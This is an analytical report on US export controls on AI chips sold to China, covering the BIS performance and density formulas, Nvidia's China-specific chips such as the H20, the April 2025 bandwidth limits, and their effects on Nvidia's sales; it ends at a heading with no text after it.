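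Demand recovered strongly in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush to buy accelerators. The Financial Times reported in August that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year for $1 billion, or around $10,000 each. They had also ordered $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. In November the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese customers had $5 billion of advanced chips on order for 2024. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had by then completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before stricter rules took effect.

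Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and the other destinations affected by the new rules had accounted for about 25% of its data centre revenue, according to Fortune (2023). That revenue was $14.5 billion in the latest quarter, so these destinations accounted for about $3.6 billion, nine times the $400 million that Nvidia had thought at risk a year earlier. The comparison is loose because the $3.6 billion includes sales to some countries other than China, but the 2022 rule clearly didn't prevent a large increase in sales.

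Some of the buying was probably stockpiling. The US government had suddenly restricted the A100, so Chinese companies had good reason to expect it to restrict the A800 too. Nvidia warned investors in the spring of 2023 that this could happen. Early buying would have raised Nvidia's sales in 2023 and lowered them later, which makes the controls look milder for Nvidia in their first year, and harsher in the following years, than if demand had been steady.

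A company's share of units sold can stay high even when the government restricts its best products. IDC counted half a million cards in the first half of 2023. If the second half matched that, the 100,000 A800s ordered by the four internet companies made up only about a tenth of the year's total. Even if other sales of the A800 and H800 came to another 200,000, most of the Nvidia cards in IDC's count would still have been other models, presumably weaker ones that had never needed a licence.

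The rule may have hurt Nvidia more by changing its customers' plans than by reducing its immediate sales. Nvidia warned in its *2023 Annual Report* (2023) that the licensing requirements could encourage Chinese customers to look for alternative suppliers in China, Europe and Israel. It also expected licensing to make its technical support slower and less certain. Judging by IDC's counts, few customers had switched by the middle of 2023, when they could still buy very good Nvidia chips.

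### Why BIS tested both properties

Using both tests allowed BIS to single out chips designed to work together in large numbers, in keeping with the narrow scope that Kendler had described. With a speed test alone, BIS would have had to require licences for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in October 2022. The card scores about 5,280, more than the A100, but it is poorly suited to large-scale training because it has no direct links to other cards and exchanges only about 64 GB/s with its host computer. A bandwidth test alone would have covered the switch chips that direct traffic in data centres, which do hardly any arithmetic.

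The fixed bandwidth limit would also have put Chinese buyers further behind in link speed with every chip generation, even if BIS had never changed the rule. The H800's links were 44% as fast as the H100's. Links on the next-generation B200 run at 1,800 GB/s, so a version cut to 400 GB/s would have had 22% of the original's link speed.

But the rule did not limit the arithmetic speed of chips with slow links, and critics focused on this gap. Fortune (2023) described Nvidia's response as a clever tweak followed by a new label, and Fortune (2024) later wrote that the compliant chips "still offered the same advanced capabilities". That claim is nearly true for running finished models but overstated for training, where the slower links did reduce performance.

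Allowing the H800 is harder to defend than allowing the A800. The government had said it wanted to keep as large a lead as possible, but less than six months after the rule, Chinese companies could order a chip with three times the arithmetic speed of the A100. It was slower than the version sold to American buyers only in the links between chips and in 64-bit arithmetic. If the purpose was to limit China's total computing power for AI, the bandwidth test was a poor way to do it, because a buyer could make up for a 10% or 25% loss of training speed by adding more chips.

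In the October 2022 rule, BIS asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for these chips. A year later, it dropped the bandwidth test and extended the controls to the A800 and H800.

### Which chips Nvidia could sell

From October 2022 to October 2023, the rules for an ordinary commercial buyer in China were as follows:

- Sold without a licence: the A30, older data centre chips such as the V100, and the RTX 4090 gaming card.
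- Licence required, with a presumption of denial: the A100, the H100 and servers containing them.
- Newly designed for China and sold without a licence: the A800 and the H800.

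## The 2023 rule and the H20

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new version of 3A090 that no longer tested how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS (2023) said it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips around the dropped test.

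Dropping the test was enough to block the A800 and H800, which both scored above the old speed limit of 4,800. But Nvidia could then have replaced them with chips that scored just under the limit, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, and a lower set of limits for weaker chips.

In the document, BIS replied to one public comment that it was keeping the bandwidth parameter in 3A090, but the new text of the entry has no bandwidth test. A bandwidth limit remains only in the entry for weaker chips, and that entry doesn't by itself require a licence for China.

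### The two measures

BIS renamed its speed score total processing performance (TPP) and gave it a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations that the chip can theoretically perform per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, so the formula has a 2. In practice, TPP is the datasheet speed times the bit length, much as in the 2022 rule. BIS still used the number format with the highest score and still ignored the "sparse" speeds in brochures.

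The formula for the new measure is:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area is the total area, in square millimetres, of all dies that do calculations and have non-planar transistors, the raised type used in advanced processes. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's density by adding a large, cheap die from an older factory. The applicable area also excludes the stacks of memory beside the processor.

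BIS said it added density to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together matched a restricted one. The H100, for example, has a TPP of 15,824 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia had divided the design into four equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800, but its density would still have been 19.4 because its area would also have been a quarter of the original.

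The 2023 rule set no limit on chips with a TPP under 1,600, whatever their density. Dividing an H100 into ten would produce chips just below that threshold, with a TPP of 1,582 each. A buyer would have to connect all ten, each with its own memory and packaging, to replace one H100.

### The limits for China

The new 3A090 has two bands for data centre chips:

| Band | Chips in the band | Sale to China |
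|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800 with density from 1.6 to under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to under 5.92 | Licence required, unless the seller notifies BIS and BIS does not object |

The exception for the lower band is called Notified Advanced Computing. To use it for China, a seller must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment under it. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale. If they don't object, the seller receives a confirmation number and can ship. Otherwise, the seller has to apply for a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. The exception doesn't cover sales to military users.

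BIS treated chips for other purposes, such as gaming, more leniently. It exempted them from 3A090 if their TPP was below 4,800, whatever their density. For chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the seller could use the notification procedure. BIS explained that without an exemption, the density limits would cover more and more ordinary chips as manufacturing improved.

A chip's marketing did not determine whether it counted as a gaming product. Kendler said that a chip could be designed for data centres even if the manufacturer did not market it for them. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gave the example of a gaming card with the kind of cooling used in servers.

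Under these limits, Nvidia had to at least notify BIS before selling any single-die data centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more in China. To avoid this requirement, a chip at that level needed a density below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, far more than any single die that chip factories normally make. Even a package containing two dies the size of the H100's could have reached a TPP of only about 2,600 within that density limit. The unrestricted ceiling was therefore about half the speed of the A100, a chip from 2020.

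### Nvidia's chips under the new limits

This table applies the two formulas to Nvidia's published speeds and the approximate areas of its dies:

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | presumption of denial |
| L40S | 733 at 8 bits | 5,864 | 609 | 9.6 | presumption of denial |
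| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 660 at 8 bits | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | notification |
| A800 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | presumption of denial |
| RTX 4090D (gaming) | 588 at 8 bits | 4,704 | 609 | 7.7 | unrestricted |
| H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | unrestricted |
| L20 | 119.5 at 16 bits | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | unrestricted |
| L2 | 96.5 at 16 bits | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | unrestricted |

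The L40S is a data centre card for both AI and graphics. The 2022 rule never covered it because, like the RTX 4090, it has no fast links to other chips. Nvidia advertised a speed of over 1.45 petaflops (1,450 trillion operations per second), but that is the sparse figure, and BIS counts only half of it.

Nvidia designed the H20, L20 and L2 for China after the rule came out, and each is just under one of the rule's limits. The L2's TPP is 3.5% below 1,600, so the rule doesn't limit its density. The L20's density is about 2% below 3.2. The H20's TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is also under 3.2. None of the three falls in the lower band, so Nvidia did not have to give BIS 25 days to consider each new order.

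The RTX 4090D, which went on sale in China in early 2024, is a slightly slower RTX 4090 with a TPP 2% below 4,800. Its density would have put it in the upper band if BIS had considered it a data centre chip. As a gaming card it was unrestricted, although its TPP is twice the H20's. It has only 24 gigabytes of memory and no direct links to other cards, which makes it a poor choice for large models.

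The density limit made the new chips expensive to produce. At the H100's density, the H20's TPP of 2,368 would need only about 122 square millimetres of silicon. To stay below a density of 3.2, Nvidia had to use at least 740 square millimetres, and it chose the H100's die with most of the arithmetic speed removed. The L20 likewise uses the L40S's die but has a third of its speed. Nvidia could have recovered some of the cost by using dies with faulty arithmetic units. It could not sell the L4, a small, efficient data centre card, because a TPP of 1,936 on a 294 square millimetre die gave it a density of about 6.6, which was in the upper band.

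Some press accounts made the rule sound stricter than it was. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* said the rule banned even lower-end data centre chips such as the A30 and A40. Their datasheets place both chips in the lower band, so Nvidia might have been able to sell them after notifying BIS. Nvidia's V100, introduced in 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, so it was still unrestricted.

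### What the H20 kept

The rule had no limit on the size or speed of a chip's memory, and it no longer limited the links between chips. Nvidia made the most of both in the H20. In the servers for which Nvidia designed both chips, the H20 compares with the H100 as follows:

| Property | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | 15% |
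| 64-bit operations per second | 34 trillion | 1 trillion | 3% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 119% |
| Links between chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |
| Power | 700 W | 400 W | 57% |

TechNode's *Nvidia may earn $12 billion from shipping one million H20 AI chips* (2024) put the H20's AI performance at less than 15% of the H100's. That is accurate for arithmetic speed but misleading for the chip as a whole, because the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The H20 is barely faster at arithmetic than the V100, which performs about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its memory is more than four times as fast as the V100's.

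For a chatbot with few users, the H20 is faster than the H100 because it reads data from memory faster. With a model of 70 billion one-byte parameters, reading the parameters for each token (a short piece of text) takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 20.9 on the H100. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the H20 generates text about 19% faster.

The H20's advantage disappears as more users share each fetch, because every user adds arithmetic. With about 37 users, the H20 spends as long on arithmetic as on fetching the parameters. Beyond about 44 users, the H100 is faster. With 200 users, each pass would take about 95 milliseconds on the H20 and still only 21 on the H100. Long conversations raise the crossover point somewhat, because the chip then has to fetch more data.

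The H20 is also much weaker at processing a question than at generating the answer. A chip can process all the words of a question in one pass, which takes few fetches from memory but a lot of arithmetic. The H20 needs about 0.95 seconds to process a text of 2,000 words or pieces of words, while the H100 needs about 0.14. An operator that still had H800s could use them to process the questions and use H20s to generate the answers.

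These calculations assume that both chips reach their peak speeds, which no chip does in practice. Published reports on the H20's performance in real use mostly compare it with Huawei's Ascend 910B, and their findings conflict. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*, which cites Reuters, the 910B was roughly 10% faster in AI work. TechPowerUp reported that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis thought the H20 was faster in practice because of its memory. Each chip could be faster at different tasks, since the 910B has more than twice the H20's arithmetic speed but less than half its memory bandwidth.

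The rule hurt training most. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and it would have needed about 13,700 H20s for the same peak arithmetic speed. At $12,000 each, they would have cost about $164 million, which a large internet company could still have afforded. The H20's fast links would have made some of DeepSeek's workarounds unnecessary, but they could not make up for arithmetic almost seven times slower.

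### The early start

Nvidia (2023) told investors on the day of the announcement that the rule would take effect 30 days after publication. It listed the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 among the chips affected. It expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong.

Six days later, on 23 October, the US government told Nvidia that the requirement was effective immediately for data centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as affected. The list excluded the L40 because its TPP is only about 2,900, and the RTX 4090 because it is a gaming card. The rest of the rule took effect on 17 November.

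The filing gave no reason for the change, as Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* noted, and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to questions. BIS may have wanted to prevent a rush of deliveries. It had defended the short notice for its 2022 rule by writing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Fortune reported that Nvidia was trying to deliver some 2024 orders early and might have to cancel more than $5 billion worth.

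Nvidia's sales of data centre products to China then fell sharply. Fortune reported that China accounted for a mid-single-digit percentage of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to January 2024. That revenue totalled $18.4 billion, so a 5% share would be about $0.9 billion, compared with about $3.6 billion from China and the other affected destinations in the previous quarter. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributed the decline to the licensing requirements. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that the US government had not granted the company a licence to ship restricted products to China, and that Nvidia had begun shipping alternatives that did not require one.

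The fall in Nvidia's sales in China is the clearest evidence that a US rule directly reduced them. It came within one quarter, while demand for Nvidia's chips was growing everywhere else, and the company had no substitute ready in large numbers. Earlier stockpiling may still have caused some of the fall.

### H20 sales in 2024

Nvidia had planned to begin producing the H20 in December 2023 but delayed the launch to early 2024. By the spring, supply was abundant and Nvidia was cutting the price to compete with the 910B. According to IDC, all Chinese vendors together had only about 20% of the cards shipped in China in the first half of 2024, which contradicts a Tom's Hardware report that Nvidia had fallen to second place there.

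Sales then picked up. In July 2024, SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would ship more than 1 million H20s to China that year for over $12 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China* gave a price of $12,000 to $13,000 per H20 and a forecast of about 550,000 shipments for Huawei's 910B. The many news stories that repeat the $12 billion figure all rely on SemiAnalysis's forecast.

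Nvidia has not published its H20 sales for 2024, but other figures make the forecast plausible. Its revenue from China was $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, which could include $12 billion of H20s as well as gaming cards and other products. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to April 2025. A licence requirement introduced that month prevented another $2.5 billion in sales, suggesting demand of about $7.1 billion in a full quarter.

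The analyst Claus Aasholm estimated in December 2024 that H20 sales were growing 50% per quarter, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well*. If sales grew at that rate throughout the year and reached $7.1 billion in early 2025, the previous four quarters would total about $11.4 billion. The same article's claim that Nvidia was earning "tens of billions" from the H20 can't be right for 2024, because it exceeds Nvidia's entire revenue from China. The best available estimate of H20 sales in 2024 is about 1 million chips, worth $11 billion to $12 billion.

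The H20 cost Chinese buyers more than the A800, which had sold for around $10,000 in 2023. The H20 was half as fast at arithmetic but had twice the memory bandwidth. Buyers presumably chose it partly for that bandwidth and partly because their software already ran on Nvidia chips.

SemiAnalysis's forecasts would give Nvidia about 65% of the combined number of H20s and 910Bs, close to the two-thirds share that other analysts estimated for 2024. But Huawei would have been ahead in total arithmetic speed. The 910B has a TPP of just over 5,000, so BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to any Nvidia application to sell a data centre chip that fast in China.

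When a commenter warned that the 2022 rule had given China's own suppliers a significant boost, BIS replied that they might try to fill gaps in the market. It said the controls were meant for "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make itself. By 2024 China was making its own chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 5,000, although Huawei could not necessarily make as many as Chinese customers wanted.

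IDC's figures are consistent with the view that the 2023 rule weakened Nvidia's position. Chinese vendors' share doubled between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, by which time the H20 had replaced the A800 and H800. But Chinese companies were also increasing production, so the rule can't explain the whole change.

### Loophole or allowance

When details of the three new chips leaked in November 2023, SemiAnalysis wrote that it had thought the United States had closed every conceivable loophole. It was surprised that Nvidia had "still found a way" to ship faster chips to China, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs*. Industry analyst Patrick Moorhead called the idea that Nvidia was trying to trick the government "laughable". He argued that the company was following the rule and that the consequences of breaking it would have been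 immense.

Both accept that the H20 was legal, but they disagree about whether BIS meant to allow a chip like it. There is good evidence that BIS meant to allow some chips. It had worked on the limits with a technical advisory committee and set exact boundaries, and it knew from the A800 that Nvidia would design chips right up to them. It also said it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible, and it concentrated on chips for training advanced models. Allowing the H20, which has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, fits that aim fairly well.

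Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, made remarks in December 2023 that support either reading. She told a defence forum that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI, she would restrict its export the next day. Later that month she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China for commercial use, but not the most powerful ones, which could train frontier models.

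The main argument for calling the H20 a loophole is that it had fast memory. BIS had justified the rule by citing the danger of China developing and deploying advanced AI models, and fast memory is very useful for deploying them. BIS had also placed chips in the lower band because a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use them to train large AI systems, and the same was true of the H20. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025. When BIS eased its policy in January 2026, it included a limit on memory bandwidth.

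BIS probably intended to allow chips with slow arithmetic and did not anticipate how useful such a chip could be with the best memory available. The million H20s of 2024 had the combined arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s, but the memory bandwidth of almost 1.2 million.

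## The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. On 14 April it added that the requirement would stay in force indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to *Form 8-K* (2025), the securities filing in which Nvidia disclosed it on 15 April. As in August 2022, BIS used an "is informed" letter rather than a published rule.

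The letter covered exports to mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. It also covered sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. A Chinese internet company therefore couldn't avoid the requirement by having H20s delivered to a subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia, for example.

### The bandwidth limits

Nvidia gave no numbers in its filing. The figures in circulation come from its US rival Intel, which told Chinese clients that its own AI chips would need a licence if they reached any one of these limits:

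- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, which presumably means the chip's links to other chips and to its host computer
- 1,700 GB/s for the two added together

The Financial Times (FT) reported Intel's message, and The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025) and TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) both repeat the FT's figures. The limits therefore come from a single original source, and BIS did not publish them. But two products that Nvidia prepared for China in the following months had memory bandwidths of 1,344 and 1,398 GB/s, which is strong evidence that the first limit was reported correctly and applied to Nvidia as well as Intel.

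The table compares the limits with the published or reported bandwidths of Nvidia's chips, in GB/s:

| Chip | Memory | Input and output | Total | Above a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 | yes |
| RTX 5090D (gaming) | 1,792 | 128 | 1,920 | yes |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 1,398 | about 128 | about 1,526 | no |
| RTX 5090D V2 (gaming) | 1,344 | 128 | 1,472 | no |
| V100 | 900 | 332 | 1,232 | no |
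| L20 | 864 | 64 | 928 | no |
| L2 | 300 | 64 | 364 | no |

The H20 needed a licence because of its memory bandwidth, which is almost three times the limit. Its total bandwidth is also almost three times what is allowed, but its input and output bandwidth is about 7% below the limit. The Sun Daily reported that the H20 far exceeds the limits, which is true only of the memory and total figures.

The combined limit stops a designer from coming close to both of the other limits in one chip. Without it, Nvidia could have sold a chip with 1,390 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,090 GB/s of link bandwidth, which would have been quite useful for training. Under the combined limit, a chip with that much memory bandwidth can have only about 300 GB/s of link bandwidth.

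### What the 2023 formula had missed

The H20 had passed the 2023 rule because the rule's formula did not include memory. The April limits do not depend on arithmetic speed, so the H20 would still have needed a licence if Nvidia had halved that speed. Because the 2023 limits stayed in force, a data centre chip now had to have both slow arithmetic and slow memory before Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

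BIS had already restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used in the H20, to China in December 2024, but only as a separate component. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee, US senators complained that this left the H20 itself unrestricted. Chinese companies could still buy 96 gigabytes of HBM with each H20.

The government said it sent the April letter because of the risk that buyers would use the H20 in a supercomputer in China or divert it to one. The supercomputer rule of October 2022 already required a licence for that use. Under that rule, a system is a supercomputer if, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres), it reaches either the 64-bit threshold that Kendler described or 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

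Shortly before Nvidia's disclosure, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, urged BIS to use this rule against the H20. IFP calculated that a cluster of about 2,700 H20s would reach the threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million, so they would have needed almost 500 separate data centres to keep each one below the threshold.

The figure of 2,700 matches the H20's speed in a shortened 32-bit format, 74 trillion operations per second. At its ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion, the threshold is about 4,500 chips, and the three companies would have needed almost 300 data centres. That is still implausible, so IFP's conclusion holds. Its claim that Tencent had probably already built a cluster above the threshold is weaker. IFP inferred this from the size of a model that Tencent may have trained on H20s, which would have taken a cluster below the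 threshold at least four months, but Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took.

The supercomputer rule applies only if the exporter knows, or has reason to believe, that the buyer will use the chips in a supercomputer. BIS required a licence for every H20, whatever the buyer planned to do with it, so the requirement did not depend on what the exporter knew.

But the legal reason doesn't explain why the April limits count only bandwidth, since the definition of a supercomputer counts arithmetic operations. Another of IFP's arguments fits the limits better. When BIS designed its earlier controls, inference mostly meant serving a finished model to users. Developers had since begun to rely on it to build models too, by having models write training text for other models, or attempt problems repeatedly and learn from the results. Newer models also reason at length before they answer.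 All of these uses need a lot of memory bandwidth, which IFP had recommended adding to the control parameters.

### Chips that stayed on sale

In April 2025, the United States extended its export controls to the H20, AMD's MI308 and their equivalents (Fortune, 2025), but it did not ban all AI chip exports to China. The newly controlled chips could still be exported with a licence, though nobody expected the government to grant one soon. Nvidia could sell the L20, the L2 and the older V100 without a licence, because they were below both the 2023 limits and the reported April ones. The L20 was a poor replacement for the H20, with less than a quarter of its memory bandwidth and no fast links to other cards. But IDC counts cards of every kind, so a company that bought several weak cards in place of one H20 would have raised Nvidia's share of units.

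In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a global licensing rule for AI chips, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration withdrew in May. The rule would have divided countries into three groups and capped the computing power that most of them could import, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). It changed little for direct sales to China. Licence applications for chips above the limits already faced a presumption of denial, and withdrawing the rule did not lift that policy.

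### What the requirement cost Nvidia

Nvidia at first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and for parts and manufacturing it had already committed to buy, but it booked $4.5 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025. Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that the government had allowed no grace period for selling the stock, and that the H20 had no market outside China. The charge reduced Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 71.3% to 61.0%.

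Many news stories gave the $5.5 billion as the cost of the restriction, but it is neither the final charge nor an estimate of lost sales. Adding the charge to the lost sales would be wrong too, because Nvidia would have used much of the written-off stock to make those sales. The company's own figures for H20 sales to China are as follows:

| Quarter ending | H20 sales to China | Sales Nvidia said it missed or might make |
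|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $2.5 billion that it could not ship |
| 27 July 2025 | none | about $8 billion lost, forecast in May |
| 26 October 2025 | about $50 million | $2 billion to $5 billion possible, if "geopolitical issues" eased |

Nvidia estimated that the licence requirement cut its sales by about $10.5 billion by the end of July. About $2.5 billion of that is firm, because it consists of orders that the company was about to ship. The other $8 billion is a forecast of what Nvidia would have sold without the restriction. Nvidia (2025) later confirmed that it sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter ending in July, but nobody can check how many they would have bought.

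The forecast probably reflected unusually high demand. heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* reported that Chinese companies had ordered more H20s early in 2025, partly because they wanted to run DeepSeek's popular models on their own servers and partly because many expected the new Trump administration to restrict the chip. IFP put the three internet companies' orders at more than $16 billion, or around $12,300 per chip. Nvidia's delivered, blocked and forecast sales for the two quarters add up to $15.1 billion, so these orders could account for nearly all of those sales.

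Nvidia's deliveries were also accelerating. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the 73 days of the quarter up to 9 April, or about $63 million a day. It would have shipped the other $2.5 billion in the remaining 18 days, at about $139 million a day. This is consistent with Chinese companies rushing to buy, but doesn't prove it, because companies often deliver more towards the end of a quarter. If Chinese companies were buying early, their orders would have fallen later in the year even without a licence requirement, and the $10.5 billion would overstate how much Nvidia lost over a longer period.

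Nvidia recovered a little of the charge. It had said in May that the H20 had no market outside China, but by the end of July it had sold about $650 million worth of the chips to an unrestricted customer elsewhere. It had already written off some of this stock, so it could add $180 million back to its profit.

IFP argued that the restriction would cost Nvidia less than the value of its lost H20 sales, because customers elsewhere were waiting for chips and Nvidia could use the same factory capacity to supply them. Nvidia's results are consistent with this, as its total revenue rose from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion in the first full quarter without H20 sales to China. However, sales elsewhere could not make up for lost market share in China.

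The loss of the H20 also shows in Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies. According to Nvidia, customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, spent $3.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025, down 63% from $8.1 billion a year earlier. Nvidia's total revenue grew 62% over the same period. The China figures are not comparable with the annual ones Nvidia used to publish, which were based on billing address. Counted by headquarters, Chinese customers spent $17.2 billion in the first nine months of the previous fiscal year, slightly more than the billing-address figure for all twelve.

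Revenue by customer headquarters also differs from sales in China, because a Chinese company may install the chips abroad. In the six months to July 2025, Chinese customers spent $13.6 billion with Nvidia, but only $4.6 billion of that was for H20s sold to China. The other $9 billion must include gaming cards and networking equipment, and probably chips for data centres outside China.

At IFP's price, $4.6 billion buys about 370,000 H20s, less than a third of the 1.21 million Nvidia cards that IDC's figures imply for the first half of 2025. The actual share could be higher, because Nvidia also sold some H20s in the first weeks of January, before its quarter began, and server makers may still have been delivering chips bought in 2024. Even so, the H20 may not have dominated IDC's count, despite its importance to Nvidia's revenue.

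### Licences and the 15% arrangement

In July 2025 Nvidia said it would apply for H20 licences and that the US government had assured it of approval. Fortune described the change as part of a trade truce with China. Washington made other concessions in the same weeks. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS dropped licence requirements for chip design software in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US companies. Some former officials objected that the United States had previously refused to bargain over its export controls, which it had justified on national security grounds.

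John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to Lutnick that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything that Chinese chipmakers could produce, particularly in its memory. He was right about the memory, but Huawei's 910B and 910C are faster at arithmetic. Nvidia defended the sales by arguing that the United States gains if developers everywhere, including in China, build on American technology. Whether Moolenaar or Nvidia was right depends largely on whether Chinese companies would otherwise buy Huawei chips or have too few chips, which depends on how many Huawei could make.

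In August 2025 the US government agreed to license sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 on the understanding that it would receive 15% of the revenue. Colette Kress told investors on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving the 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it.

The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles to the payment. The US Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, though it allows user fees. The Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to collect fees for considering or issuing an export licence. The government would therefore have trouble defending the payment as a tax or a licence fee, and it would also struggle to call the payment voluntary if the companies had to pay to get their licences. The service reached no conclusion, because the details of the arrangement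 were still emerging, but suggested that Congress could prohibit such payments or authorise BIS to charge fees.

Fortune (2025) dated the first licences to July, but Nvidia said in a filing quoted by Capital Brief that the government granted them in August. By the end of that month, Nvidia had not shipped any chips or earned any revenue under them. Kress thought sales of $2 billion to $5 billion were possible in the quarter to October, of which the US government's 15% share would have been $300 million to $750 million.

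Actual sales were small, at about $50 million according to a summary of Nvidia's filing for that quarter by Game Industry Library (2025). The total had reached about $60 million, or roughly 5,000 chips, by the time of Nvidia's annual report (*Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*). Early in 2025, Nvidia had sold that many H20s to China in a day. The US government's 15% share of the $60 million would have come to about $9 million.

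US licensing explains why there were no sales between April and July, when Nvidia had customers and stock but no licences. It explains much less from August, when some Chinese customers could buy under licence but bought very little, while Beijing was advising companies against the H20. The 15% payment and doubts about its legality may have slowed some deals, but they can hardly account for a shortfall of billions of dollars. In August 2026, Nvidia still assumed no data centre computing revenue from China in its forecasts.

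### The RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia could not easily turn the H20 into a chip that met the April limits. The H20 has six stacks of HBM, each with 16 gigabytes of memory and about 670 GB/s of bandwidth. Using only two stacks would have brought the chip just below the 1,400 GB/s limit but left only 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model.

Nvidia turned to GDDR7, a graphics-card memory that is cheaper than HBM and offers plenty of capacity but is much slower. The Congressional Research Service describes a May 2025 plan for a chip based on Nvidia's RTX Pro workstation cards, with GDDR7 in place of HBM. The press used several names for such designs, including B30 and B40. The RTX Pro 6000D was the one that reached the market. Reuters reported in August 2025 that its memory bandwidth was 1,398 GB/s, just below the limit of 1,400 GB/s.

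Nvidia had done much the same with its gaming cards. The RTX 5090D, which it launched in China in January 2025, has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. In August it introduced a second version there with three-quarters of that bandwidth. The April letter may not have been meant to cover gaming cards, but Nvidia evidently preferred to stay below the limit.

The RTX Pro 6000D was much worse than the H20 for inference. With its memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, it takes about 50 milliseconds to read the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte each, compared with 17.5 milliseconds on the H20. A chatbot with few users would run at just over a third of the speed. The new card was no better suited to training, because it had no fast links to other cards. If BIS treated it as a data centre chip, Nvidia also had to keep its TPP below 2,400 to sell it freely, so its arithmetic could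 not have been much faster than the H20's.

The licence requirement left Nvidia, for the first time under the US controls, without a China-specific chip that excelled at something, as the H800 had at arithmetic and the H20 at memory bandwidth. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D by October 2025, weeks after it became available. Chinese buyers might well have found the chip too slow, but the ban came before demand for it could be properly tested.

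### The B30A

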